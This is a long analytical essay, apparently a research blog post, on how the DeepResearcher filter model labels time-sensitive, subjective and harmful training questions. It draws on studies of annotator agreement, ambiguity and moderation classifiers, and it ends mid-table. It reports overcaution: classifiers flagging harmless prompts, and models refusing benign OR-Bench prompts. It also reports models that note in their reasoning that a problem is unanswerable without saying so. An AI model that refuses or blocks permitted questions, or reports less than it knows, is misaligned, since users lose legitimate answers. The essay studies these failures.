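Estimates of how common these questions are depend heavily on the labeller. Pletenev and colleagues used EG-E5 to label samples from several datasets. *When Benchmarks Age* used Qwen2.5-14B to label each question three times and took the majority label. Zhang and Choi paid three crowdworkers to label each question.

| Dataset | EG-E5 | Qwen2.5-14B | Crowdworkers |
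|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 18% | 10.19% | about 15% |
| TriviaQA | 6% | 2.22% | — |
| HotpotQA | 10% | — | — |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.1% (doubtful) | — | — |

Qwen's stricter definition, which requires a verifiable factual answer, explains some of the differences between the first two columns. The differences are too large to be sampling error, since with 500 questions per dataset, the 18% could be off by three or four points and the 6% by about two. Even Qwen's lower rates may be too high, because a small human check found that Qwen had flagged some questions with stable answers.

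The crowdworkers' labels show how much people can disagree about whether a question depends on time. They could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". For Natural Questions items whose answers came from ordinary paragraphs, 11.1% of labels were "yes" and another 15.6% were "maybe". Counting the maybes would raise the rate to almost 27%, and a filter model seems likely to count them if its prompt says an answer "may change". For items whose answers came from tables, 41.6% of labels were "yes", perhaps because people use tables for sports records and lists of episodes. Across all their datasets, Zhang and Choi measured agreement of 0.62 on Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two labellers, which is reasonable but well below what a clear boundary would produce.

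Their definition also differs from the others. A question counts as time-dependent if its correct answer differs between two dates, so "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" qualifies because the country moved its capital in 1997. A labeller who thinks only about the future, or who doesn't know the history, would probably call the answer stable.

The 0.1% rate for 2WikiMultiHopQA is hard to believe. Pletenev and colleagues state that they used 500 questions from each dataset, and 0.1% of 500 is half a question. Their examples include two time-sensitive questions from this dataset, about where Karin Stoltenberg's husband works (the stored answer is the United Nations, but he has died) and who is married to the performer of "Les Rois du Monde". They also report that a model answered 34.2% of the dataset's mutable questions correctly, which is only possible if there were at least 38 of them. Either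 the rate is a mistake or it describes a different sample.

These two examples also show why multi-hop questions are easy to mislabel. The performer of a recorded song doesn't change, but the performer's spouse can. One changeable link makes the whole question time-sensitive, so the filter model has to check every link.

Even with a doubtful figure in the mix, the rates give a rough idea of how much a filter should remove. Take a pool of 80,000 questions in the proportions of DeepResearcher's training set:

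18% × 10,000 + 6% × 10,000 + 10% × 30,000 + 0.1% × 30,000 = 5,430 time-sensitive questions, or 6.8%

Using Qwen's rates for the first two datasets would lower the total to about 4,270, or 5.3%. If the true rate for 2WikiMultiHopQA were 5%, the total would rise to 6,900, or 8.6%. HotpotQA contributes more than half of the original estimate, and its rate comes from one small classifier and 500 questions.

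### Answers that can change and answers that have changed

Most of those 5,430 questions would probably still have correct reference answers. *When Benchmarks Age* describes an automated search, run over two days in July 2025, for the current answer to every question that Qwen had labelled time-sensitive. The stored answer differed from the one found online for 24.19% of these questions in Natural Questions (about 193 of 798) and 37.05% in TriviaQA (about 93 of 251). Only about 2.5% of all questions in Natural Questions and 0.8% of all questions in TriviaQA had both the label and an outdated answer.

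A filter that deletes every time-sensitive question therefore removes about four questions from Natural Questions, and about three from TriviaQA, for each stale answer it removes. The true ratios may be higher, because annotators who reviewed 105 of the search results judged only 89.52% of them accurate. If the other 10% or so were wrong answers that made a good reference answer look outdated, the share of time-sensitive questions with stale answers would be closer to 15% in Natural Questions and 30% in TriviaQA. The filter would then remove between six and seven questions from Natural Questions for each stale answer.

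Zhang and Choi found much faster change. Of 476 time-sensitive items from Natural Questions, 209 (44%) had a new answer by February 2021, just over three years after the start of 2018. If every item had the same chance of changing each year, that chance would be roughly 20% based on their figure and about 4% based on the one in *When Benchmarks Age*.

Both studies drew on the same dataset, so the difference must come largely from which questions they counted. Zhang and Choi deliberately included many questions with answers in tables, and their crowdworkers had to write a timeline with the current and previous answers. Qwen only had to classify an answer as one that could change. Its label therefore covers many facts that could change but rarely do, as well as some that change every season.

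Deletion can still be reasonable, because a correct answer today may be wrong by the time someone reuses the dataset, and DeepResearcher's developers had far more questions than they needed. But developers could keep many good questions by checking the current answer or attaching a date to the question. Those who prefer to delete could still keep some of them by using a label that shows how soon the answer is likely to change.

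### Twelve steps instead of yes or no

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) proposes such a label. Its dataset, RecencyQA, contains 4,031 questions, each with an estimate of how soon its answer will change. The scale has twelve steps: within an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year or a few years; after many years; and never.

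The scale lets a developer account for the age of the reference answers. DeepResearcher's were roughly five to eight years old, so an answer expected to change within "a few years" was probably out of date, while one expected to last "many years" was probably still correct. If the developers had collected fresh answers a week before training, they could have kept both kinds of question. Questions whose answers change within days would still have been a problem, because DeepResearcher can reuse saved search results for several days (Zheng and colleagues give seven as an example), and the model might lose the reward for answering with last Monday's interest rate.

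A yes-or-no label also can't capture questions whose rate of change varies. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" can have a new answer within hours during the Games and then the same answer for years. Piryani and colleagues call such questions non-stationary, and 1,121 of their 4,031 questions (28%) have this label. Whether a non-stationary question is safe to keep depends on when the developer intends to train.

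That 28% is probably too high. Piryani and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B place each question on the scale 13 times and took the most common answer. Three newer models, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then voted on whether the rate of change depended on context. But if Llama's 13 answers were not all the same, the question was labelled non-stationary even when the newer models had voted the other way. A split between "a few years" and "many years" may only reflect Llama's uncertainty, yet the procedure treats it as evidence that the question's rate of change depends on context.

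Six graduate students checked 240 of the questions, with three students labelling each. Their majority choice matched the dataset's step 76% of the time and came within one step 81% of the time. They agreed with the dataset on whether the rate of change depended on context 78% of the time. Surprisingly, most of the disagreements about steps were larger than the difference between neighbours such as "a week" and "a few weeks". The students also saw a short description of the situation with each question, which a filter model would not normally get. Llama had written these descriptions to suggest a particular step, and the developers kept only those from which Llama chose the intended step every time.

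Models without the descriptions did worse. The best of six, Google's Gemma 3 27B, chose the exact step for 52% of questions after seeing a few worked examples, and came within one step for 79%. None of the six was a reasoning model, but Piryani and colleagues also asked them to reason step by step. This raised accuracy for three models and lowered it for the other three, compared with a plain prompt. The largest Qwen model improved from 37% to 43%, while Apertus, which is similarly large, fell from 30% to 22%. Models trained to reason may do better, but these results are little evidence that writing out the reasoning is enough.

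Describing the situation did not reliably help either. In one test, Gemma labelled each non-stationary question twice, with two descriptions that called for different steps. It was right 47% of the time with one description and 45% with the other, but right on both for only 15% of questions. If the two results were independent, it would have been right on both for about 21%. Gemma apparently tended to stick with one label when the situation changed, so adding today's date to a filter prompt, though easy, might help less than expected.

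The exact step matters less for filtering than it does for these scores. A developer with eight-year-old reference answers needs to know only whether an answer is likely to have changed in eight years. Confusing "a day" with "a month" makes no difference to this developer, but confusing "a few years" with "many years" does, even though the two are neighbours and the more lenient score does not penalise the mistake. The useful figure would be accuracy on either side of a chosen cutoff, which Piryani and colleagues do not report.

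## Labelling subjective questions

Unlike a time-sensitive question, which has a correct answer on any given day, "What is the best smartphone?" never has one. In their prompt for DeepSeek-R1, Zheng and colleagues define a subjective question as one whose answer "may be subjective and not based on facts", which is mostly circular. This definition could cover four different kinds of question: matters of taste, disputes about values, questions with several correct readings, and factual questions on which experts disagree.

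### Taste, values, ambiguity and expert disagreement

The smartphone question is a matter of taste. Two people can agree about every phone's price, camera and battery and still choose different phones. A filter model will almost certainly flag the question, although a very literal one could let it through because reviewers base their verdicts on facts.

"Is it wrong to eat meat?" is a question about values that the prompt clearly covers. Deletion matters more here, because a stored "yes" or "no" would reward the trained model for taking a moral position. Other value questions are harder to classify. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, paid annotators to score texts for subjectivity, and one annotator wondered whether "all humans have a right to clean drinking water" is an objective statement. A lawyer could answer from treaties, but a philosopher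 might reply that treaties don't settle the question.

"When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" has two correct answers. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for the cinema release. Both dates are facts, so the question is "good" under DeepResearcher's definition. If the reference answer is "16 November 2001", an attempt that gives the premiere date scores 0.67, because two of its three words match. An attempt that answers "4 November 2001 premiere, 16 November 2001 in cinemas" is more informative but scores only 0.5, because the extra words count against it.

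The question "Does moderate drinking protect the heart?" doesn't depend on anyone's taste and presumably has a true answer, but researchers have argued about it for decades. Under a literal reading of the prompt, the question should pass the filter because each side bases its answer on facts, but a cautious filter model might label the answer as one that "may be subjective". The stored answer would record one side of the argument.

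*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, has separate categories for questions that depend on personal viewpoint, questions with no commonly agreed answer, and questions whose intent is unclear. More detail would clarify what the asker meant about Harry Potter, but it would not help with a question whose answer nobody knows. The different kinds of question also need different repairs, as the table shows.

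| Kind of question | Example | Likely label under DeepResearcher's prompt | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | What is the best smartphone? | subjective | Ask which phone a named magazine ranked first in a named month |
| Values | Is it wrong to eat meat? | subjective | Ask what a named thinker or religion teaches |
| Several correct readings | When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | good | Say "in cinemas", or store both dates |
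| Expert disagreement | Does moderate drinking protect the heart? | good or subjective | Ask what a named study concluded |

Some questions fit more than one row, or a different label. "Which tea is the healthiest?" comes from the dataset that Pletenev and colleagues built to test the time-sensitive label. Their linguists labelled it mutable, and the small classifier trained on their labels called it evergreen. Neither could choose "subjective", because Pletenev and colleagues treated every question as factual. A filter model given DeepResearcher's prompt could label the question time-sensitive because new research may change the ranking, or subjective because "healthiest" could mean best for sleep, teeth or blood pressure. The question would be deleted under either label, but a developer who keeps time-sensitive questions by adding a date would end up with "Which tea was the healthiest in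 March 2025?", which is no easier to score.

A small change of wording can also change whether a question is subjective. The guidelines for the same dataset recommend "Isaac Newton" as the reference answer to "Who is considered the founder of physics?", though they note that Galileo and Descartes made significant contributions. The words "is considered" make this a question about reputation, which a search can more or less settle. Without them, "Galileo Galilei" would be a defensible answer but would score 0.

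### Half of Natural Questions has several answers

Ambiguity is by far the most common of the four problems in at least one of DeepResearcher's sources. Min and colleagues had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 Natural Questions items, and the workers found more than one answer for 47% of the training questions, 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. The training figure is probably too low, because only one worker looked at each of those questions. If the 47% rate held for the 10,000 Natural Questions items in DeepResearcher's training set, about 4,700 would be ambiguous.

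Many of those ambiguous questions would do little harm. Most people who ask when a film came out mean the cinema release, and if the reference answer and nearly all the attempts follow that reading, the reward works. Problems arise when the readings are equally natural. "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" could refer to either of two American football players, one with 69.5 sacks and the other with 91.5. In a sample of 100 ambiguous items, 23% had an unclear person or thing, as in this example, 39% had an unclear event, and 13% depended on when someone asked (an item could have more than one problem). DeepResearcher's time-sensitive label might catch the last group, but nothing in its prompt is aimed at the rest.

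A stricter prompt might not catch them either, because the ambiguity often appears only after some research. The football question looks clear to anyone who has heard of only one Clay Matthews. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) asked ten chat models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, to label 1,000 of these questions as ambiguous or unambiguous. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions, but several also flagged more than half of the clear ones. If a model flagged 70% of the 575 ambiguous questions and 60% of the 425 clear ones, about 61% of the questions it flagged would be ambiguous, compared with 57.5% if it picked questions at random.

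Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. This made the models more likely to call a question clear, and no better at spotting ambiguous ones. A search tool could help a filter model check whether an author is still alive, but this result suggests that it would help less with ambiguity unless the prompt included an instruction to look for competing answers.

### A filter that needed two votes

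Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested whether models give different facts to different people, such as a medical historian and a conspiracy theorist. For this they needed questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the asker. They ran sample questions from five datasets through two classifiers and kept only those that both classified as objective. One classifier was a simple statistical model that was trained on questions people had labelled for subjectivity and had an F1 score of 0.91 on test questions. The other was Claude Sonnet 3.5, given a few worked examples.

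| Dataset | Sampled | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1,000 | 993 | 0.7% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 1,000 | 986 | 1.4% |
| GPQA (expert-written science questions) | 448 | 439 | 2.0% |
| TabFact (statements about Wikipedia tables) | 1,000 | 895 | 10.5% (the paper prints 0.5%) |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research questions) | 1,000 | 809 | 19.1% |

SimpleQA's annotators required every question to have a single, indisputable answer, so most of its seven removals were probably mistakes. If the two classifiers made mistakes at the same rate on TriviaQA, about half of the 14 removals there would also be mistakes. That is a small loss for a developer with plenty of questions. The counts don't measure how many subjective questions both classifiers missed, but letting either classifier remove a question should reduce that number.

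They also suggest that DeepResearcher's filter had few subjective questions to find in TriviaQA. Quiz writers avoid questions that the losing team could dispute.

The PubMedQA figure is more than thirteen times the TriviaQA one, and I doubt that taste explains much of it. A typical question in PubMedQA asks whether statins taken before heart-bypass surgery make an irregular heartbeat less likely afterwards. Whether the drug has that effect doesn't depend on who asks. But the dataset permits "maybe" as well as "yes" and "no", because its sources leave some questions open. Some medical questions do include a value judgement. Whether hospitals should screen everyone for a rare disease depends partly on how much money and worry an early diagnosis is worth. But most of the 191 removed questions were probably unsettled, or just written in the cautious style of medical research, which a classifier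 trained on other kinds of question could mistake for opinion.

Whether a question is unsettled or subjective affects what a developer should do with it. An unsettled medical question is a poor source of rewards if its stored answer comes from one study and a web search finds three others. But people want a research model to handle such questions, and calling them subjective hides the fact that a rewrite, such as "What did this trial conclude?", would make them usable.

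### Whether reasoning models notice disagreement

To label a question subjective, a filter model has to recognise that sensible people would answer it differently. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on whether reasoning models are good at this. It compares DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models from the same series with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. DeepResearcher also uses DeepSeek-R1 as its filter model, which makes the study unusually relevant to it.

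The models read texts that several people had already labelled. There were five datasets: one of hate speech, three of emotions in online comments, and one of preferences between chatbot answers. Each model saw the guidelines for human annotators and a request to consider possible disagreement, then estimated what share of people would say yes, for example to "Is this post hateful?" For each text, the error is:

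error = |share of people who said yes − share the model predicted|

If three of five people call a post hateful and the model predicts 90%, the error is |0.6 − 0.9|, or 0.3.

Ni and colleagues made 50 paired comparisons, covering every model size and dataset, with and without worked examples. On texts where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models had the smaller error in 18% of comparisons. On a random sample, where people mostly agreed, the figure was 62%. Ni and colleagues also measured how well models could tell which texts in the random sample people would disagree about. The reasoning models did better in 40% of those comparisons, which is too close to half to mean much.

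Those percentages are based on the number of wins, not their size. With prompts that, like DeepResearcher's, contained no worked examples, the average error on the disputed hate-speech posts was 0.207 for chat models told to think step by step, 0.222 for reasoning models and 0.233 for chat models that answered immediately. The same order held for three of the other four datasets. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with a chat model that isn't asked to reason could therefore make estimates of disagreement slightly less accurate.

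Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since step-by-step prompting improved the chat models in 70% of comparisons on the disputed texts. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with one right answer may have led DeepSeek-R1 to treat every problem as having one. They read a sample of cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1 focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat model took people's different backgrounds into account. This fits the explanation, but the sample was small and excluded cases where the two models agreed.

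Better support comes from an experiment that changed the reward. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained a model to detect sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language using GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepResearcher. Part of the reward depended on how closely the model's confidence matched the split among human annotators. If 60% of people call a post offensive, a model that calls it offensive with 90% confidence gets 0.7 for this part, and one with 60% confidence gets the full 1. After training, the model's confidence matched human disagreement more closely, and it remained about as good at choosing the majority label. Other parts of the training also taught the model about disagreement, so the improvement wasn't all due to the reward, but reinforcement learning clearly doesn't have to make a model ignore other opinions.

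None of this tests question filtering directly. Predicting that 60% of people will find a post hateful is much harder than noticing that "best smartphone" asks for an opinion. When Ni and colleagues asked for the single most likely human label, and repeated the request ten times, the reasoning models beat the chat models in 62.5% of comparisons. That task may be closer to the filter's job, because DeepResearcher's prompt also asks for a single label. The weakness with disputed texts would probably matter most for borderline questions, such as who the villain of *Macbeth* is. A model that expects everyone to agree would tend to miss that such questions are subjective, while the word "may" in the prompt pushes it towards deleting them, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

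Results on how models answer questions are even less direct evidence of how well they label them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with reasoning training declined to answer unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the same models without it. But these models often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning, so the result doesn't show that they are worse at recognising such questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally register that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so. A model used as a filter labels the question instead of answering it, so it can express its doubt in the label.

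### How far people agree with one another

Disagreement among people limits how well any filter can score. Gailit and colleagues had four people rate 1,000 Estonian web pages and news articles from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). The correlation between any two people ranged from 0.525 to 0.675, where 1 would mean their scores rose and fell together perfectly. GPT-5's correlation with each person ranged from 0.593 to 0.798, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, and in some cases better.

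A model can correlate more strongly with individual annotators than they do with each other. Suppose each person's score combines a view that everyone shares with some personal noise, and two people's scores correlate at r. A model that predicted the shared view exactly would correlate with each person at √r. With r at 0.6, which is typical of these annotators, the limit is about 0.77. GPT-5 got close to this limit with some annotators and fell well short with others.

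Part of the noise comes from the same person judging differently on different days. After four months, two annotators rescored 250 of the texts, most chosen because the first scores had been far apart. Their new scores correlated with their own old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. One annotator said that after several very subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. GPT-5 was much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.98 between runs, but it made systematic mistakes. It tended to rate a news story as subjective if the story quoted someone's opinion, whereas people recognised that the journalist was only reporting it. A filter model with the same tendency might delete "Which critic called this film a masterpiece?", which has a factual answer.

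*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the filter's task of deciding which questions to delete than scoring whole documents from 0 to 100 does, because it labels single messages from people who ask chatbots things like "Is this relationship right for me?" The team had a model sort more than 200,000 real prompts by what the user wanted, such as a judgement or a decision. The researchers settled the categories by discussing batches of 100 prompts until no new category emerged. For example, they counted a request for "a good place to start" as asking for a strategy, not a decision. Labels like these describe what someone wants from a chatbot, not whether a question has one right answer. Agreement between several models would be weaker evidence that a label is right than agreement with people, since *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that model judges tend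 to overlook the same things on subjective items.

Who does the checking also matters. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks as factual or as expressing a feeling, a moral judgement or an appreciation. The students often disagreed with one another, even after a semester of practice. Language models came closer than the students to an experienced linguist's labels, but one linguist's labels are a narrow standard for such a subjective task.

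Good agreement with experts on chatbot messages would be weak evidence that a labeller works well on quiz questions, few of which are subjective. A labeller that wrongly flagged 5% of the suitable questions would delete about 50 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Akpinar and colleagues' filter removed only 14 TriviaQA questions, so it must have wrongly flagged much less than 5% of the suitable ones.

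## Labelling harmful questions

A filter model can label a question "harmful" for three reasons. The asker may want help to do harm, as in "How do I poison a neighbour's dog without getting caught?" The truthful answer may offend people without helping anyone do anything dangerous. Or the question may touch on a sensitive topic, such as religion or war, though both it and its answer are harmless.

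DeepResearcher's prompt doesn't separate these meanings. Zheng and colleagues define a harmful question as one whose answer "may be harmful or offensive", but a few lines later they tell DeepSeek-R1 to choose the label if the question "may cause harmful answers", omitting "offensive". DeepSeek-R1 isn't given the reference answer, so it has to predict one. The labelling prompt doesn't mention that the trained model will reply with only a name, a number or a short phrase. A filter model that predicts a full chatbot reply, with background and practical detail, will label more questions harmful than one that predicts a single word.

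### Three quiz questions

The answer to "Who assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand?" is "Gavrilo Princip". The question helps nobody commit murder and would offend very few people, but it is about a political killing.

The answer to "Which poison does the murderer use in Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*?" is "strychnine", which would not help anyone poison someone. A filter model might rate a longer answer as more harmful, because the plot depends on real chemistry.

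Two questions can test the same fact even though only one has an offensive answer. The answer to "From which language does South Africa's most notorious racial slur come?" is "Arabic". If a quiz writer instead asks which slur comes from the Arabic word for "unbeliever", the answer is the slur itself.

| Question | If "harmful" means seeking help to do harm | If it means an offensive answer | If it means a sensitive topic |
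|---|---|---|---|
| Franz Ferdinand's assassin | keep | keep | delete |
| The poison in the novel | keep | keep | probably delete |
| The language a slur comes from | keep | keep | delete |
| The slur that comes from Arabic | keep | delete | delete |

The definition of "harmful" therefore determines whether a quiz dataset keeps much of its history, crime fiction and etymology. The safety rules that Choi and colleagues wrote for their Korean test set use the broadest definition, since they exclude politics and religion as topics, although their filter model let borderline cases through for people to judge.

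### Where a classifier gets its rules

Many moderation classifiers learn a fixed taxonomy (a list of harm categories) during training. Meta's Llama Guard started with six categories and later moved to a list of 13 from the industry group MLCommons, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). Taxonomies differ a good deal, as the two used in *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) show. WildGuardMix, a set of labelled chatbot conversations, has 13 categories under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. AEGIS 2.0, a similar dataset, has 22, including "Profanity", "Needs Caution" and "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy". A question about who started a conspiracy theory fits that last category much better than any in WildGuardMix.

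A developer who disagrees with a learned category usually has to retrain the classifier, and may not be able to see which category caused a deletion. Chance and Chang (2026) point out in *Policy Over Purpose* that WildGuard, a classifier trained on WildGuardMix, outputs only whether a request is harmful, not why.

Other classifiers take their content rules as input at run time, along with the text they judge. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write rules for it and how long to make them. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system in which each request can switch categories on or off and set the detector's sensitivity. With these designs, a developer could allow questions about slurs and forbid requests for poisons by editing a few lines.

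A developer can also give the model no rules and rely on whatever it learned in training. DeepResearcher comes close to this, because "harmful or offensive" adds little to the label itself. Other developers have written rules but don't publish them. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their data, and found that recent ones tend to describe harm filters only in general terms. Google's Gemini developers state that they remove harmful content "based on our policies".

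### How closely models follow supplied rules

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model reads several sets of rules at once and must judge a text correctly under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts, against 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the model it was built from. Accuracy on each set of rules can be much higher than these figures, because one error makes the whole text count as a failure. If there were five sets of rules and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right for about 47% of texts.

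OpenAI also admits that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's written reasoning sometimes refers to rules that the developer never supplied. Performance also varies with the task. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks the recorded actions of AI agents against numbered rules written by the user. One version was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another.

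Chance and Chang tested supplied definitions on a hard case, reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. They took 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post, and the majority called about 59% of them reclaimed. The models' agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, which is close to chance. Most of the models were from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as a harmful request. Its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, and these posts weren't requests, but a filter that behaved this way would probably delete any quiz question containing a slur.

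Giving models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved the labels of some and worsened those of two others. Google's ShieldGemma takes its rules as text and returns the probability of a violation. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model simply became more lenient. Although the probability did fall for derogatory uses, this conclusion seems slightly harsh, because it fell about twice as much for the reclaimed uses the rule was meant to protect.

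### What reasoning adds

Sreedhar and colleagues asked whether a classifier labels harm better if it reasons first. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, to label WildGuardMix examples directly, and other copies to write out their reasoning before the label. They tested the models on seven ordinary safety benchmarks and on two with unfamiliar rules. Some of those rules contradicted the training data, for example by allowing slurs in a game. The table gives average F1 scores for the harmful label.

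| Model | Ordinary benchmarks | Unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, not trained to label harm | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's general reasoning, but not to label harm | 0.684 | 0.836 |
| Trained to label directly | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Trained to reason, then label | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Trained to write one sentence, then label | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Trained both ways, reasoning switched off | 0.847 | 0.855 |

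On the ordinary benchmarks, reasoning raised the score by only 0.009. One sentence of reasoning, about 15 tokens, worked as well as the usual 300 tokens, and a model trained both with and without reasoning did slightly better still with reasoning switched off. Most of the small benefit seems to come from training on reasoning rather than from writing it out for each question.

Reasoning helped more with unfamiliar rules, where it raised the average score by 0.033. Nearly all of that gain came from the benchmark whose rules clash with ordinary ideas of safety. On that benchmark's game scenario, the score rose from 0.720 to 0.865. On the other benchmark, which includes bans on tax and financial advice, the average rose by only 0.005.

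The model in the second row of the table is the most relevant to DeepResearcher, because it has general reasoning ability but no training in harm labelling. It did much worse than plain Llama on the ordinary benchmarks and better on unfamiliar rules. On the tests of judging a user's prompt, the task closest to labelling a question, it scored 0.738 and Llama scored 0.798. DeepSeek-R1 has more than eighty times as many parameters, so its scores could be quite different. But if reasoning mainly helps a model apply a text it has been given, it may not help DeepSeek-R1 much here, because DeepResearcher's prompt contains very little to apply.

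Sreedhar and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 only to write the reasoning that the other models learned from. They gave it the correct label for each example and had it justify that label, so the experiment doesn't show how well R1 would have labelled the examples on its own.

Reasoning makes a filter slower, but the extra time matters little to a developer who filters a dataset once. The direct classifier took 0.019 seconds per example, and unrestricted reasoning added 171%. At those averages, 300,000 questions would take about 95 minutes without reasoning and a little over four hours with it. The delay matters more for a chatbot that checks every message.

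Written reasoning might also help a person find out why the filter deleted a question, though it is an imperfect record. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes Arbiter, a classifier that writes the best case for calling a prompt safe, then the best case for calling it unsafe, and chooses between them. Two people read its reasoning for 200 prompts. In about 15% of cases, the written conclusion didn't match the label Arbiter then gave.

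### False alarms on harmless questions

XSTest is a standard test of whether models overreact to alarming words. It has 250 harmless prompts, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?", and 200 harmful ones. Testers can use it to count how often a model refuses to answer, or how often a classifier labels a harmless prompt unsafe. Only the second count directly measures the kind of labelling a filter model does.

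*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) compares how well several classifiers label the prompts in XSTest. Its own model, LR-Guard, is a faster version of Arbiter that weighs the two cases without writing them out. The counts below for the Llama Guard models are calculated from their precision and recall.

| Classifier | Harmless prompts flagged (of 250) | Harmful prompts missed (of 200) |
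|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 (3.2%) | 40 (20%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 17 (6.8%) | 45 (22.5%) |
| Arbiter | 12 (4.8%) | 6 (3%) |
| LR-Guard | 10 (4.0%) | 9 (4.5%) |

Llama Guard 3 has the fewest false alarms but misses a fifth of the harmful prompts, so a low false-alarm rate isn't enough to recommend a classifier. False-alarm rates are probably lower on ordinary quiz questions, because the prompts in XSTest are meant to trip classifiers up. But dangerous questions are so rare in quiz data that most of the questions a filter deletes as harmful could still be harmless.

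LR-Guard's instructions cover only a prompt that "requests or encourages" harmful, illegal, abusive or dangerous actions. A classifier that followed them would let through all three quiz questions above, including the version whose answer is a slur.

A harm classifier's good result on one test is weak evidence that it will do well on another. The same LR-Guard model, trained on WildGuardMix, wrongly flagged 6% of the safe prompts in WildGuardMix's test set and 40% of those in AEGIS 2.0's. The two sets differ in both their prompts and their content rules, but the prompts can't explain the whole gap, because a version trained on AEGIS 2.0 wrongly flagged only 16% of the same AEGIS prompts. Much of what looks like error in a harm classifier may come from applying the content rules it was trained on to a test that uses different ones.

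*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 classifiers and finds that the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 block a lot of safe content, while others let too much unsafe content through.

Refusal tests often give more alarming numbers. OR-Bench is a large collection of harmless prompts that sound unsafe. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model with no added safeguards left 16% of a sample of 400 OR-Bench prompts unanswered. When a separate classifier could also block prompts, 35% went unanswered. The 35% includes both blocks and refusals. If the model refused the same prompts both times, the classifier blocked between 19% and 35% of the sample, depending on how many of those prompts the model would have refused anyway.

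The same experiment shows that refusal is only weakly tied to labelling. An instruction that primed the model to refuse raised the unanswered share to 86%, although no classifier had labelled anything. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, also counts a prompt as refused if the company hosting the model blocks it. This suits a biologist who wants an answer, but it doesn't measure how the model would label the question. DeepSeek-R1 might refuse to explain how a toxin works and still label a question about the toxin's name "good", or do the reverse.

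### How much models disagree about the same sentence

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hostile phrases (the total of 958,500 hateful sentences implies 54) and, in most cases, a call to act against the group. Because every group appeared with the same phrases, differences between groups could come only from how a system treated the group's name. The researchers also wrote positive and neutral sentences. They deliberately gave the chat models no definition of hate speech, so the study is a fair test of relying on a model's own training.

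The systems were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API, an older tool that scores toxicity. Each gave a score from 0 to 1. On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service.

| Sentences | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
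| Hateful, about "woke people" | 0.943 (Mistral moderation) | 0.417 (OpenAI moderation) |
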